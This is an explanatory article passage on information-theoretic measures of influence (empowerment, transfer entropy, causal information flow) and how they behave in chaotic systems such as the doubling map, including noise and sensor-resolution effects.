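# Empowerment and causal information flow in chaotic systems

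## What do empowerment, transfer entropy and causal information flow measure, and what is a chaotic amplifier?

Empowerment, transfer entropy and causal information flow measure, in bits, how much one part of a system influences another, such as how much an animal's movements affect what it later senses, or how much one neuron affects its neighbour. Neuroscientists, physicists, economists and roboticists use such measures, partly because the same formulas apply to any system that can be described with probabilities. A chaotic system, such as the weather, follows deterministic rules, but a tiny difference at the start grows until the system's later states are very different. In such a system, a very small cause can get a very high influence score, and it is not obvious what that score means.

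The meteorologist Edward Lorenz posed the best-known version of the problem. Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* reports that he had typed figures from a printout into a forecasting program. The printout had shortened .506127 to .506, and the forecast came out dramatically different. Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, later asked whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He left the question open, partly because such a local disturbance might never cross the equator. But he argued that if one flap can cause a tornado, so can every other flap by that butterfly and by millions of others, and that a flap that can cause a tornado can just as well prevent one. He proposed that over the years such disturbances don't change the number of tornadoes, and at most change the order in which they occur.

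A butterfly's wingbeat may determine whether a storm occurs, but the butterfly cannot cause or prevent a storm at will. A measure that assigns the butterfly several bits of influence may be correct. Whether those bits amount to any kind of control depends on what exactly the measure counts.

### Bits, and a lamp switch

Take a switch with two positions that works a lamp. If someone sets the switch by tossing a fair coin, an observer who has not looked is torn between two equally likely positions. Entropy puts a number on that uncertainty:

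H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

It is 1 bit for the fair coin. It is 0.47 bits for an owner who leaves the switch up nine days out of ten, because the observer can usually guess its position.

Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells, on average, about another. It is the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

When the coin sets the switch and the lamp always follows, the mutual information between switch and lamp is 1 bit. If the wire is cut, it is zero. If a bad contact makes the lamp do the opposite one time in ten, it is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. Mutual information has no direction, because you learn exactly as much about the switch from the lamp as you do about the lamp from the switch.

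It also depends on the owner's habits. An owner who never touches the switch brings its entropy to zero, and the mutual information falls to zero too, though there is nothing wrong with the wiring. Channel capacity removes this dependence. It is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

The reliable switch has a capacity of 1 bit and the faulty one 0.53 bits, even if nobody ever uses them. Claude Shannon developed these quantities in the 1940s to measure how fast a telephone line or a telegraph could carry messages, but their definitions don't depend on messages, so they apply equally well to a switch.

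### Empowerment

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, and in a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, applied channel capacity to agents. The input is whatever the agent might do, and the output is what its sensor reads afterwards. Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's possible actions to a later state or sensor reading, starting from a given state x:

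E(x) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | x)

Here A is a sequence of actions the agent could take from x, p(a) is the probability of choosing a particular sequence a, and S is the later state or reading.

People who build adaptive systems usually write a new utility function, a rule that scores situations as better or worse, for every task. Klyubin and two colleagues, all at the University of Hertfordshire, wanted one function for every organism. They also wanted it to be local, so that an animal could follow it without knowing the whole world or remembering a long past. They suspected that evolution needs something like this, because death alone gives a small population too little feedback. They argued that the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account all provide options. Good players of the board game Othello had already found that, other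 things being equal, it is better to be in positions that allow many moves.

Different actions may have the same result, so the number of actions available to an agent does not determine its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues say that an agent with a hundred actions but only one perceptible result has no control, and its empowerment is zero. An agent that can reliably put the world into either of two states it can tell apart has 1 bit of empowerment. They also calculate empowerment on an infinite square grid, where the agent can stay put or step to one of four neighbouring cells. There are 3,125 possible sequences of five actions but only 61 possible final positions, so the five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. Adding a box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent can also influence where the box ends up. This gain disappears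 if the agent's sensor does not register the box.

The title of one of the 2005 papers calls empowerment a "universal agent-centric measure of control", and the other paper sums up the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". In *Empowerment*, a later introduction, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) credit the measure with being local, universal and independent of any task. But they say no work had yet settled the hypothesis that evolved organisms behave as if they were maximizing their empowerment.

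Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, which generally differs from what it does. The maximum in the formula runs over all the ways the agent might choose its actions, and the agent need not follow any of them. An agent that sits still on the grid forever has the same empowerment, 5.93 bits, as one that never stops moving. Salge and colleagues stress that an empowerment-driven agent does not choose its actions using the probabilities that achieve the maximum. It works out how it could affect the world and then does something else, such as moving to a place where it could affect the world more.

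The 2005 papers also use the phrase "control or influence" as if the two were the same. On the grid they are the same, because an agent that knows the rules can pick any of the 61 cells and walk there. The number of results it can bring about is therefore also the number it can bring about at will. The definition doesn't guarantee this in other systems, as a household example shows.

The formula for E(x) uses the exact state x, which is a substantial assumption because the agent may not know the state, even though whoever does the calculation does. For example, a corridor lamp has a switch at each end, and flipping either switch changes the lamp. A person at one end cannot see the lamp or the far switch, which is equally likely to be up or down. For either position of the far switch, the near switch determines whether the lamp is on, so E(x) is 1 bit in both states. But averaged over the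 two states, the lamp is on half the time whether the near switch is up or down, so a capacity computed from those averages is zero. Salge and colleagues call the first calculation state-dependent empowerment and the second context-free empowerment. They cite a proof that context-free empowerment can never exceed the average state-dependent empowerment, and that partial knowledge of the state gives a value in between.

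Looking at the lamp changes what the person can do, because they can flip the switch if they see that it is dark. Actions that respond to what the agent observes are called closed-loop, while open-loop actions are fixed in advance. Nearly all of the early work on empowerment was open-loop, because treating a whole sequence of actions as a single input simplifies the calculation. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most cases.

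### Measures for systems that nobody is operating

Empowerment needs an agent with actions to choose from. A physicist with two recordings, of a heart and a pair of lungs for example, has no such thing and wants to know which drives which. Mutual information is a poor guide, because two processes with a shared past can have a great deal in common while neither affects the other. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed transfer entropy for the purpose:

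T(X → Y) = I(past of X; next Y | past of Y)

Transfer entropy measures how much the observed past of one process improves prediction of another beyond what the other's own past provides. In one test, Schreiber used a row of 100 simple chaotic maps, each feeding the next. At one coupling strength, the row settled into a fully predictable alternating pattern. The mutual information between neighbours was then 1 bit, while the transfer entropy was zero, as it should be when no information is passing. But transfer entropy is calculated from observations alone. In recordings from a sleeping patient, it was higher from heart rate to breathing than in the other direction, and Schreiber conceded that both might be responding to some outside trigger.

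The way to rule out such a trigger is to interfere. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare this to following the water in a river by adding a dye that the river does not already contain. Their causal information flow is the mutual information between a variable set by intervention and its effect:

I(X → Y) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y | do(x)) log₂ [ p(y | do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y | do(x′)) ]

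The first sum runs over the values x, the second over y and the one in the denominator over x′. Here do(x) means that someone forces X to take the value x, whatever would normally have determined it. Suppose that X and Y both copy a hidden coin toss W. Anyone who sees X then knows Y, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. But forcing X to a new value does not change Y, so the causal information flow from X to Y is zero.

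Empowerment is also a causal measure, which Salge and colleagues describe as the largest causal information flow that any choice of interventions could produce. Ay and Polani's measure takes the intervention probabilities p(x) as given, while empowerment uses the probabilities that maximize the flow.

Feedback raises a further difficulty. Let an agent's sensor give a random bit at every step, and let the agent's next action simply copy it. Over n steps the actions and the readings share n − 1 bits of mutual information, though the actions affect nothing. Directed information avoids the mistake by adding up, step by step, what the actions so far tell about the present reading beyond what the earlier readings already told:

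I(Aⁿ → Sⁿ) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Sᵢ | S₁…Sᵢ₋₁)

Directed information is zero for the copying agent. In *Directed Information*, Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Hans Marko in the 1960s and the present definition to James Massey in 1990. They show that directed information never exceeds mutual information, and that the difference is the information that flows from earlier readings to later actions. Each term in the directed information sum is the transfer entropy computed from the full past, plus the information shared by the action and the reading at the same instant. For closed-loop agents, directed information replaces mutual information in the formula for empowerment.

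### The doubling map

The doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, is one of the simplest chaotic systems. Its state is a number x between 0 and 1, and each step doubles x and drops any whole part. Starting from 0.3, x goes to 0.6, then 0.2 (1.2 without its whole part), 0.4, 0.8 and back to 0.6. A second point that starts one millionth higher, at 0.300001, follows nearly the same path at first.

| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.300001 | Gap |
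|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.600032 | 0.000032 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.201024 | 0.001024 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 0.432768 | 0.032768 |
| 18 | 0.2 | 0.462144 | 0.262144 |
| 19 | 0.4 | 0.924288 | 0.524288 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.848576 | 0.048576 |

The gap between the two points stays very small for the first ten steps. By step 19 it is more than half the range. At step 20 the points are close together again, because doubling takes the gap past 1 and the whole part is dropped. After that, knowing the position of one point doesn't usefully help to predict the other unless both starting values are known very precisely.

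In binary, doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that crosses the point. A millionth is about 2⁻²⁰, a change in the twentieth binary digit, and after 19 steps that digit has become the first. The large difference was therefore present from the start as a small difference in a later digit. An ordinary computer stores a little over fifty binary digits, so it runs out of them after some fifty steps and returns zero from then on, whatever the true orbit would have done.

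The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate, and it is positive in a chaotic system. For a one-dimensional map f, it is the long-run average of log₂ |f′(x)|, where f′ is the slope of the map at each point the trajectory visits. The doubling map has slope 2 everywhere, so its exponent is one bit per step. Lorenz estimated that small errors in the large-scale weather pattern double in about three days, or a third of a bit per day, and that errors in the position of a single cloud double within hours. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for weak actions, empowerment depends on how sensitive later states are to what the agent does. One limiting case of the paper's general formula for empowerment is a Lyapunov exponent restricted to the directions in which the agent can push.

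Chaos requires mixing as well as separation. Doubling without dropping the whole part pulls points apart just as fast, but they run off towards infinity in the order in which they started and are easy to forecast. In a mixing system, any spread-out set of starting states comes to cover the whole range of states in the system's fixed long-run proportions. In symbols, if μ(B) is the long-run share of region B, mixing means that for any two regions A and B, the fraction of states starting in A that are in B after n steps approaches μ(B) as n grows. For the doubling map, the long-run share of an interval is its length. After 20 steps, the starting points in an interval of width 2⁻²⁰ together cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly and exactly once. Single points can be exceptions. The orbit from 0.3 settles into a repeating cycle of four values, but the total length of all such points is zero.

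Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, argues that mixing defines chaos. She concludes that knowing a system was in a particular region long enough ago makes almost no difference to the probability of any event one might want to forecast. This is compatible with the table of the two trajectories, where changing the starting point by a millionth greatly changed the position at step 19 of the same map. Werndl's conclusion applies when we know only that the state lay somewhere in a region, however small, while the table compares two exact points.

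Now put an agent into the map. It can give the starting point x₀ one kick, a, of anything from 0 up to 2⁻²⁰, and then it must wait. Its sensor divides the range from 0 to 1 into 256 equal cells and reports which one the state is in, which amounts to reading the first eight binary digits. After n steps the state is

xₙ = 2ⁿ(x₀ + a) mod 1

The two trajectories in the table look identical to this sensor until step 12. After 20 steps, the states produced by the possible kicks are spread over the whole range and reach all 256 cells. The map then acts as a chaotic amplifier, which is a chaotic system viewed as a device that turns small inputs into large later differences.

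A radio amplifier keeps its output in proportion to its input, so a slightly stronger signal gives a slightly louder sound and a listener can turn the knob towards the volume they want. The doubling map amplifies kicks in proportion only while the stretched-out kicks fit into its range. After 30 steps they have wrapped round the range 1,024 times, and kicks that differ by only half a billionth end up about half the range apart.

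### Influence and steering

An agent has influence over an outcome if the outcome depends on what the agent does. All the measures above quantify some form of that dependence, actual or potential. They treat every outcome alike, so swapping the labels on the sensor's 256 cells would not change their values.

Steering means making a chosen outcome more likely than it would be if the agent did nothing or acted at random, whichever outcome in a range is chosen. Requiring this for every outcome in the range rules out lucky coincidences, such as an agent that can bring about only one outcome and happens to have it as its target. How far an agent steers can also be measured in bits, by how narrow a target it hits, but this is a different quantity from channel capacity.

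The person in the dark corridor can influence the lamp but cannot steer it. Flipping the switch always changes the lamp, but no position of the switch makes light more likely than darkness. One glance at the lamp would let the person steer it, even though the wiring, the switch and the state-dependent empowerment of 1 bit stay the same. In the doubling map, the agent would need to know the starting point to more than twenty binary digits to tell which kick leads to which cell.

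## How many bits of influence does a chaotic amplifier give?

Empowerment can be calculated exactly for the doubling map. The agent knows its starting point x₀ exactly, chooses one kick a between 0 and 2⁻²⁰, and reads its 256-cell sensor n steps later. The system is deterministic, so each kick leads to one cell. Choosing one kick for each reachable cell and using those kicks equally often maximizes the information between the kick and the sensor reading. The agent's empowerment is therefore log₂ of the number of cells it can reach.

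### Counting the cells

The possible kicks put the state in an interval of width 2⁻²⁰, and every step doubles that width. A sensor cell is 2⁻⁸ wide, so after n steps the interval is 2ⁿ⁻¹² cells wide. It is narrower than one cell before step 12 and covers the whole range at step 20. The count for an agent that starts at 0.3 is as follows.

| Step | Width of the interval, in cells | Cells within reach | Empowerment, in bits |
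|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 1/2 or less | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 13 | 2 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 14 | 4 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 16 | 16 | 17 | 4.09 |
| 18 | 64 | 65 | 6.02 |
| 19 | 128 | 129 | 7.01 |
| 20 | 256 | 256 | 8 |
| 30 | 262,144 | 256 | 8 |

The values between steps 12 and 20 are slightly higher than a whole number of bits because an interval 16 cells wide usually overlaps 17 cells, beginning partway through one and ending partway through another. Apart from this, empowerment is zero at first, then rises by about one bit per step, the map's Lyapunov exponent, and then stays at 8 bits.

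The binary digits of the state also show this. Each step deletes the leading digit, so at step n the sensor reads digits n + 1 to n + 8 of x₀ + a. A kick of up to 2⁻²⁰ can set the digits from the 21st onward. At step 13 the sensor reads digits 14 to 21, and the agent can affect one of them. At step 20 it reads digits 21 to 28, and from then on every digit it reads depends on the kick.

A kick can also change earlier digits through a carry, as adding 1 to 1,999 changes all four digits. This happens when a cell boundary is within reach of the kick. An agent that starts at 0.5 − 2⁻²¹ can cross the boundary at 0.5 or stay below it, so it has 1 bit of empowerment from the beginning. Such starting points are rare. A boundary is within reach for one starting point in 128 at step 5 and for one in four at step 10.

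Salge and colleagues warn about this effect. In their example, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the calculation rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent then appears more empowered at 1.5 than at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere. They regard the difference as an artefact unless the rounding reflects what the agent's sensor can distinguish. In the doubling map the cells belong to the sensor, so the early bit is genuine. But it comes from where the cell boundaries lie, and a system without chaos would show it too.

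### A dial with the same score

If the map were replaced with a dial that had 256 positions, each setting the sensor directly to one cell, the empowerment would also be 8 bits. Empowerment depends only on how many outcomes the agent can produce and tell apart, so it is the same for the dial and the chaotic amplifier from step 20 onward.

The two devices require very different precision. At step 20, the kicks that lead to a particular cell lie in a single interval 2⁻²⁸ wide, or about four billionths. At step 30, they lie in 1,024 separate intervals spread across the range of possible kicks, each about four trillionths wide. Every further step halves the width of the intervals and doubles their number. The empowerment stays at 8 bits throughout because the calculation assumes that the agent can set its kick with unlimited precision.

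Without that assumption, empowerment can fall back to zero. Suppose the dial controls the strength of the kick and has only 256 settings, spaced 2⁻²⁸ apart. Empowerment still rises to 8 bits at step 20. At step 21, pairs of kicks lead to the same state, and empowerment drops to 7 bits. It loses another bit at each step and reaches zero at step 28, when all 256 kicks lead to the same state because the agent could set only digits 21 to 28 and the map has deleted them all.

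*Information Flow through a Chaotic Channel* (Metzler, Bar-Yam and Kardar, 2003) studies a similar limitation. A sender encodes a message in the starting state of a system, and a receiver reads a later state, both with the same finite resolution. Chaos makes this communication harder. If the sender can choose one of the 256 cells of the doubling map, but not the position inside the cell, the message occupies the first eight digits and is gone after eight steps. For chaotic systems in general, Metzler and colleagues expect the message to disappear at a rate close to the Lyapunov exponent.

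The main example was the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), which is chaotic for most values of r between about 3.57 and 4 and otherwise settles to a point or a cycle. Over very short times, the receiver got the most information about the starting state when r was near 4, where chaos is strongest. For smaller r, the map squeezed the starting states into a narrower range, which lost more information than chaos did. Over long times, the only information that survived was which point of a cycle the system was on.

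The Lyapunov exponent can be the rate at which an agent gains or loses influence, depending on how fine its actions are compared with the sensor's resolution. When the actions are too fine for the sensor to detect, the agent gains influence because chaos amplifies their effects to the sensor's scale. If the actions are only as fine as the sensor's cells, their effects are visible at the start, and the agent loses influence as chaos scrambles them.

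### Why the sensor sets the number

Empowerment ends at 8 bits because the sensor has 256 cells. With 65,536 cells, it would start to rise at step 4 and reach 16 bits at step 20. With a perfect sensor, which reports every digit of the state, empowerment would be infinite from the start.

Salge and colleagues explain infinite empowerment with a channel that copies a real number from input to output. A real number has infinitely many digits, and a noiseless channel delivers all of them, so a single use can carry any amount of information. This does not require chaos. An agent that adds a real number a to an otherwise constant state has infinite empowerment, and so does an agent whose effects halve at each step, because half of a real number still has infinitely many digits. In computer simulations, empowerment is finite but equally uninformative. Unless two action sequences produce exactly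 the same stored number, it equals the logarithm of the number of sequences the programmer allowed.

A finite and meaningful value requires a limit on what the agent can distinguish. This can be a set of cells or some random error. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, add a small random error with standard deviation ε to a deterministic system whose state is a single number. For small ε the capacity is approximately

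C ≈ log₂(length of the reachable set) − log₂(ε√(2πe))

when the reachable states form an interval. Since the error term is the same in every state, Daubt and Redder propose to leave it out when comparing states, and to use only the logarithm of the reachable length, or of the reachable volume in higher dimensions. In the doubling map, this logarithm is −20 at the start, rises by one per step, and stops at zero when the reachable set fills the range. If the sensor's errors are about a thousandth of the range, the formula gives 7.9 bits from step 20 onward, almost the same as for 256 cells. Halving the errors would add one bit, with no change in the agent or in the map.

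### Shaw's account of information production

The doubling map amplifies differences that are too small for the sensor to detect until it can detect them. Shaw (1981), in *Strange Attractors, Chaotic Behavior, and Information Flow*, made this movement between scales the central feature of chaos. He argued that a chaotic physical system is an information source, adding information to its large-scale variables that the initial conditions did not contain. In simple cases, the average rate at which it adds information is the Lyapunov exponent. A smoothly flowing liquid has a negative rate and is an information sink, since differences between its possible starting states die out. When the flow becomes turbulent, the rate turns positive, and new information accumulates until it displaces the initial data and prediction fails.

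An observer who watches the doubling map through the 256-cell sensor knows eight binary digits of the state. Each step replaces one of them with a digit the observer did not know, so all eight are replaced after eight steps.

*Chaos*, a popular article Shaw wrote with three fellow physicists (Crutchfield, Farmer and colleagues, 1986), describes chaotic systems as "a kind of pump" that raises microscopic fluctuations to visible size. It compares the process to kneading a drop of dye into dough. Stretching makes small differences large, and folding keeps the dough compact and erases large differences. Twenty rounds stretch the drop to over a million times its original length, the same factor as twenty steps of the doubling map. In another example, with idealized billiard balls that lose almost no energy, a player who neglects the gravitational pull of one electron at the edge of the galaxy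 will mispredict the cue ball's path within a minute.

Pompe, Kruscha and Leven (1986), in *State Predictability and Information Flow in Simple Chaotic Systems*, corrected Shaw's rate. The Lyapunov exponent averages over the places where a map stretches and where it contracts, but contraction in one place does not cancel the uncertainty that stretching produces elsewhere in the same step. One of their maps multiplies small distances by 6 60 percent of the time and halves them the rest of the time. Its exponent is 0.6 log₂ 6 − 0.4, or 1.15 bits per step, while the uncertainty after one step is at least 0.6 log₂ 6, or 1.55 bits. In general, the exponent is therefore only a lower limit on this uncertainty, but it is exact for maps that stretch everywhere, such as the doubling map.

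The same distinction matters for empowerment, because empowerment is defined for a particular state and number of steps. In one step, an agent gains log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of sensitivity in a stretching region of that map and loses one bit in a contracting region.

Pompe and colleagues also objected to Shaw's phrase "information production" and preferred "uncertainty production", because the quantity is what remains unknown to an observer who measured only the initial state. A chaotic system amplifies an agent's action and the thermal motion of molecules in the same way, so the new digits are evidence of what the agent did only if the agent set them, and are noise if they come from thermal motion.

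### The general formula for small actions

Tiomkin and colleagues turned the link between sensitivity and empowerment into a formula that covers systems with many variables and many actions. Let the state change according to

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ) + g(xₖ)uₖ + noise

Here uₖ is the action at step k, f is the system's own rule, and g determines how an action pushes the state. The derivation begins with the path that the system would follow without any actions or noise. If the actions are small, the state stays near this path, and its deviation δx obeys a linear rule:

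δxₖ₊₁ = Jₖ δxₖ + gₖuₖ + noise

Jₖ is the Jacobian, the table of slopes of f at step k of the undisturbed path. It tells how each component of the next state responds to a small change in each component of the present one. An action at step r first enters through gᵣ, and every later step then multiplies its effect by another Jacobian:

∂xₙ/∂uᵣ = Jₙ₋₁Jₙ₋₂ … Jᵣ₊₁gᵣ

Placing these sensitivities side by side, for all the actions in the sequence, gives the sensitivity matrix F. The final deviation is then

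δxₙ = Fu + z

where u is the whole sequence of actions and z is the noise in the reading. In the doubling map with one kick, every slope is 2, and F is the single number 2ⁿ. The linear rule holds there as long as the amplified kicks fit into the map's range.

With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the equation for δxₙ describes a standard problem in communication engineering. The capacity stays finite only if the actions are limited, since an agent with unlimited strength could space its actions so widely that noise would never make one look like another. The usual limit is on power, the average square of the action, which may not exceed P. Salge and colleagues admit that this limit is mainly a mathematical convenience, and that a fixed range of actions, such as kicks from 0 to 2⁻²⁰, would often be more realistic.

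Consider first a single action u that reaches the sensor with amplification s, so that the reading is su + z. If the noise has variance N, the reading has a variance of at most s²P + N. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, namely ½ log₂(2πe × variance). Choosing Gaussian actions therefore maximizes the uncertainty about the reading. Subtracting the entropy of the noise leaves

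C = ½ log₂(1 + s²P/N)

The fraction s²P/N is the signal-to-noise ratio at the sensor. The capacity is close to zero when this ratio is small, and grows by one bit with each doubling of s once the ratio is large.

For several actions and several state variables, F mixes everything together. But any matrix is equivalent to a rotation (possibly with a reflection), followed by a separate stretch along each axis and another rotation. The stretch factors s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values of F. Rotations lose no information, so the problem splits into independent channels, one for each stretch. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the capacity is

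C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + sᵢ²pᵢ)

where the maximum runs over all ways of dividing the power P into shares pᵢ. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, rescaling the readings makes it equal before the calculation begins.

A procedure called water-filling finds the best shares. A little extra power in channel i adds information in proportion to 1/(pᵢ + 1/sᵢ²), so moving power to channels where this value is higher increases the total information, until the value is the same in all the channels in use. This gives pᵢ = L − 1/sᵢ², or zero if that is negative, with the level L chosen so that the shares add up to P. The power fills the channels like water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor, where the strongest channels are deepest and fill first.

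For example, suppose that in one state the system stretches the agent's pushes 8 times in one direction and leaves them unchanged in another. With total power P = 0.5, the best choice is to put all the power into the stretched direction, which gives a capacity of 2.52 bits. In a second state, the system stretches pushes 4 times in both directions. Splitting the power evenly is best and gives 2.32 bits, so the first state ranks higher. With P = 3, the first state gives 4.01 bits and the second gives 4.64. The order reverses because a weak agent's empowerment depends mostly on the largest stretch, while a stronger agent can also use the others. Salge and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal in calculations for a pendulum.

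The gains in the capacity formula must be the squares of the singular values, because power is a squared quantity. The published paper by Tiomkin and colleagues and the earlier introduction by Salge and colleagues both use the singular values without squaring them. The doubling map shows that this is a mistake. Its only singular value is 2ⁿ, so the unsquared formula gives a growth of half a bit per step, but counting cells gives one bit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) shares three authors with Tiomkin's paper and writes the capacity in terms of F times its transpose, which gives the squares.

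### Control Lyapunov exponents

If an agent gives a single push and then waits a long time, F becomes a product of many Jacobians and one g. In a typical case its singular values grow or shrink like 2 to the power nλᵢ. Tiomkin and colleagues call the rates λᵢ the control Lyapunov exponents. These are the ordinary Lyapunov exponents, restricted to the directions in which the agent can push. The matrix from which the paper derives them is

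Λ = lim (FFᵀ)^(1/n)

for n going to infinity, where Fᵀ is the transpose of F. The logarithms of its eigenvalues are twice the Lyapunov exponents. For the doubling map, FFᵀ is 4ⁿ, Λ is 4, and log₂ 4 is 2, while the exponent is 1. The power 1/(2n) would give the usual values.

Because the control exponent counts only directions the agent can push, it can be negative even in a chaotic system. The baker's map, a mathematical version of kneading, stretches a square to twice its width, squeezes it to half its height, cuts it in two and stacks the pieces. The map is chaotic, with exponents of +1 and −1 bit per step. But an agent that can push only up or down has a control exponent of −1, and after 20 steps the effect of its push has shrunk by a factor of about a million. A push with even a slight sideways component would grow.

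When the only noise is in the sensor, each positive control exponent eventually adds its own value to the capacity at every step, for as long as the linear approximation lasts. In this case a chaotic system gives high empowerment, and empowerment grows faster when the agent can push in a larger number of unstable directions. But z can also contain noise that entered the system before the final state.

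### Sensor noise and process noise

One equation is enough to separate the two kinds of noise:

x′ = ax + bu + w

Here u is the action, b is its strength and a is the factor that multiplies the state at every step. With a = 2, the equation describes the doubling map before wrapping. The random term w is process noise, which enters the dynamics, so the system amplifies it along with the action. The sensor noise v enters only when the agent reads the result. If the agent acts only at the first step, its action enters after the first multiplication, so after n steps the system has amplified it n − 1 times.

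With sensor noise only, of variance V, the capacity is

C = ½ log₂(1 + a²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾b²P/V)

Once the amplified action stands out from the noise, this grows by log₂|a| bits per step. With process noise only, of variance W, the noise from every step grows as well, and the capacity is

C = ½ log₂(1 + a²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾b²P / [W(1 + a² + … + a²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾)])

The amplification now appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the signal-to-noise ratio. For a = 2, the ratio starts at b²P/W and falls towards three quarters of that value.

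The following values are for a = 2 and an initial signal-to-noise ratio of 10⁻⁶, so the action is typically a thousand times smaller than the noise.

| Steps | Capacity with sensor noise only, in bits | Capacity with process noise only, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.0000005 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.0000005 |
| 15 | 4.04 | 0.0000005 |
| 20 | 9.03 | 0.0000005 |

The system, the action and the initial ratio are the same in both columns, but the noise enters in a different place. As a result, the two capacities differ by a factor of more than ten million after 20 steps.

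The data-processing inequality explains why waiting cannot help against process noise. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. After the first step, the action can affect later states only through the state x₁. So no later state can contain more information about the action than x₁ does, even if the system amplifies the action's effect. The inequality also holds when all the noise is in the sensor, but there it sets no useful limit, because x₁ is free of noise and contains infinite information about the action. Amplification lets the sensor read more of that information.

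If the agent acts at every step instead of once and divides the same total power optimally among its actions, the capacity with process noise only is ½ log₂(1 + b²P/W) for any number of steps. This does not depend on a, so a stable system, in which disturbances die away, has the same capacity as an unstable one. Chaos has an advantage only if the agent acts once and then waits. In a stable system, later noise soon outweighs the action's effect, while in the unstable one the effect grows along with the noise and keeps three quarters of its initial signal-to-noise ratio.

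Tiomkin and colleagues noted in an earlier preprint of their paper that process noise passes through the same amplifications as the control signal. They concluded that comparing empowerment between states requires including sensor noise. The choice of sensor noise therefore largely determines how much empowerment unstable states receive. Shah and colleagues apply the same reasoning to groups. In their model, each agent treats the other agents' actions as noise that reaches it through the shared dynamics. For a single butterfly, the wingbeats of all other butterflies would be noise of this kind.

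### When chaos gives high empowerment

Real systems have both kinds of noise, and chaotic ones also have a limited range. In the doubling map with process noise, the influence of an old action therefore disappears, whereas the linear formula, which leaves out the range, predicts a constant signal-to-noise ratio forever. Suppose a random jolt of about 2⁻³⁰, a thousandth of the agent's largest kick, hits the state at every step. At step 20 the amplified jolts blur the state by about a quarter of a cell, and the agent still has nearly 8 bits of influence. At step 25 they blur it over about eight cells, which leaves roughly 5 bits. By about step 30 they have spread over the whole range, and the reading contains almost no information about the kick. Making the jolts a thousand times weaker would delay this by only ten steps.

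Chaos gives high empowerment if the agent's action is large compared with the process noise but initially too small for the sensor to detect. Even then, empowerment is high only for a limited time, after the action's effect has grown to the sensor's scale and before the noise has grown to that scale too. If the process noise is much larger than the action from the start, chaos doesn't give high empowerment at any horizon, however good the sensor is.

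## Do transfer entropy and causal information flow score chaos differently from empowerment?

The calculation that gives the doubling map 8 bits of empowerment uses the agent's exact starting point. Transfer entropy and causal information flow can also be 8 bits, or zero, depending on how their formulas treat that starting point. A model with a single hidden bit is enough to show why.

### An amplifier with one hidden bit

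An agent chooses an action A, which is 0 or 1. Out of its sight, a fair coin N also comes up 0 or 1, and the outcome is

Y = A XOR N

XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The corridor lamp is an example, with N as the position of the far switch. In a chaotic amplifier, the later digits of the starting point correspond to N.

Suppose the agent also tosses a fair coin to choose its action. Y then equals 1 with probability one half whether A is 0 or 1, so the mutual information between A and Y is zero. With one action, one reading and no earlier record, transfer entropy and directed information equal the mutual information, so they are zero too. The causal information flow is also zero, because forcing A to be 0 or 1 leaves the probability of Y = 1 at one half. An experimenter who can set A but cannot see N therefore learns no more than a passive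 observer.

The answer is different for anyone who knows N, because the action then determines the outcome. Y equals A if N is 0 and the opposite of A if N is 1, so the mutual information given N is 1 bit. Transfer entropy is also 1 bit if it conditions on N, and causal information flow is 1 bit if the experimenter holds N fixed. Empowerment, as with the corridor lamp, is 1 bit if the state in its formula includes N and zero if it does not. Klyubin and colleagues mention in a footnote to one of their 2005 papers that knowing the state of a channel may increase its capacity, but they leave this out of their treatment.

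LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, use the same model to warn about computer experiments. Such experiments often test for influence by running a simulation twice, with one small change in the second run, and comparing the results. If both runs use the same N, the outcomes always differ, which suggests that A transmits a bit. But if N is noise that arises after the action, fixing it in advance means the comparison tests something different. LuValle and colleagues prove that the comparison is exact for a deterministic system with a known start and a two-valued outcome. A fair choice between changing the start and leaving it unchanged then shares 1 bit with the outcome if the two runs differ, and none if they agree.

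### The parity of a long sum

A longer version of the model adds a thousand whole numbers, each equally likely to be odd or even, and outputs whether the total is odd. Changing any one of the numbers from odd to even changes the output. Chaotic systems resemble this sum because many small disturbances could each have changed the outcome, and there is no more reason to call one of them the cause than any other.

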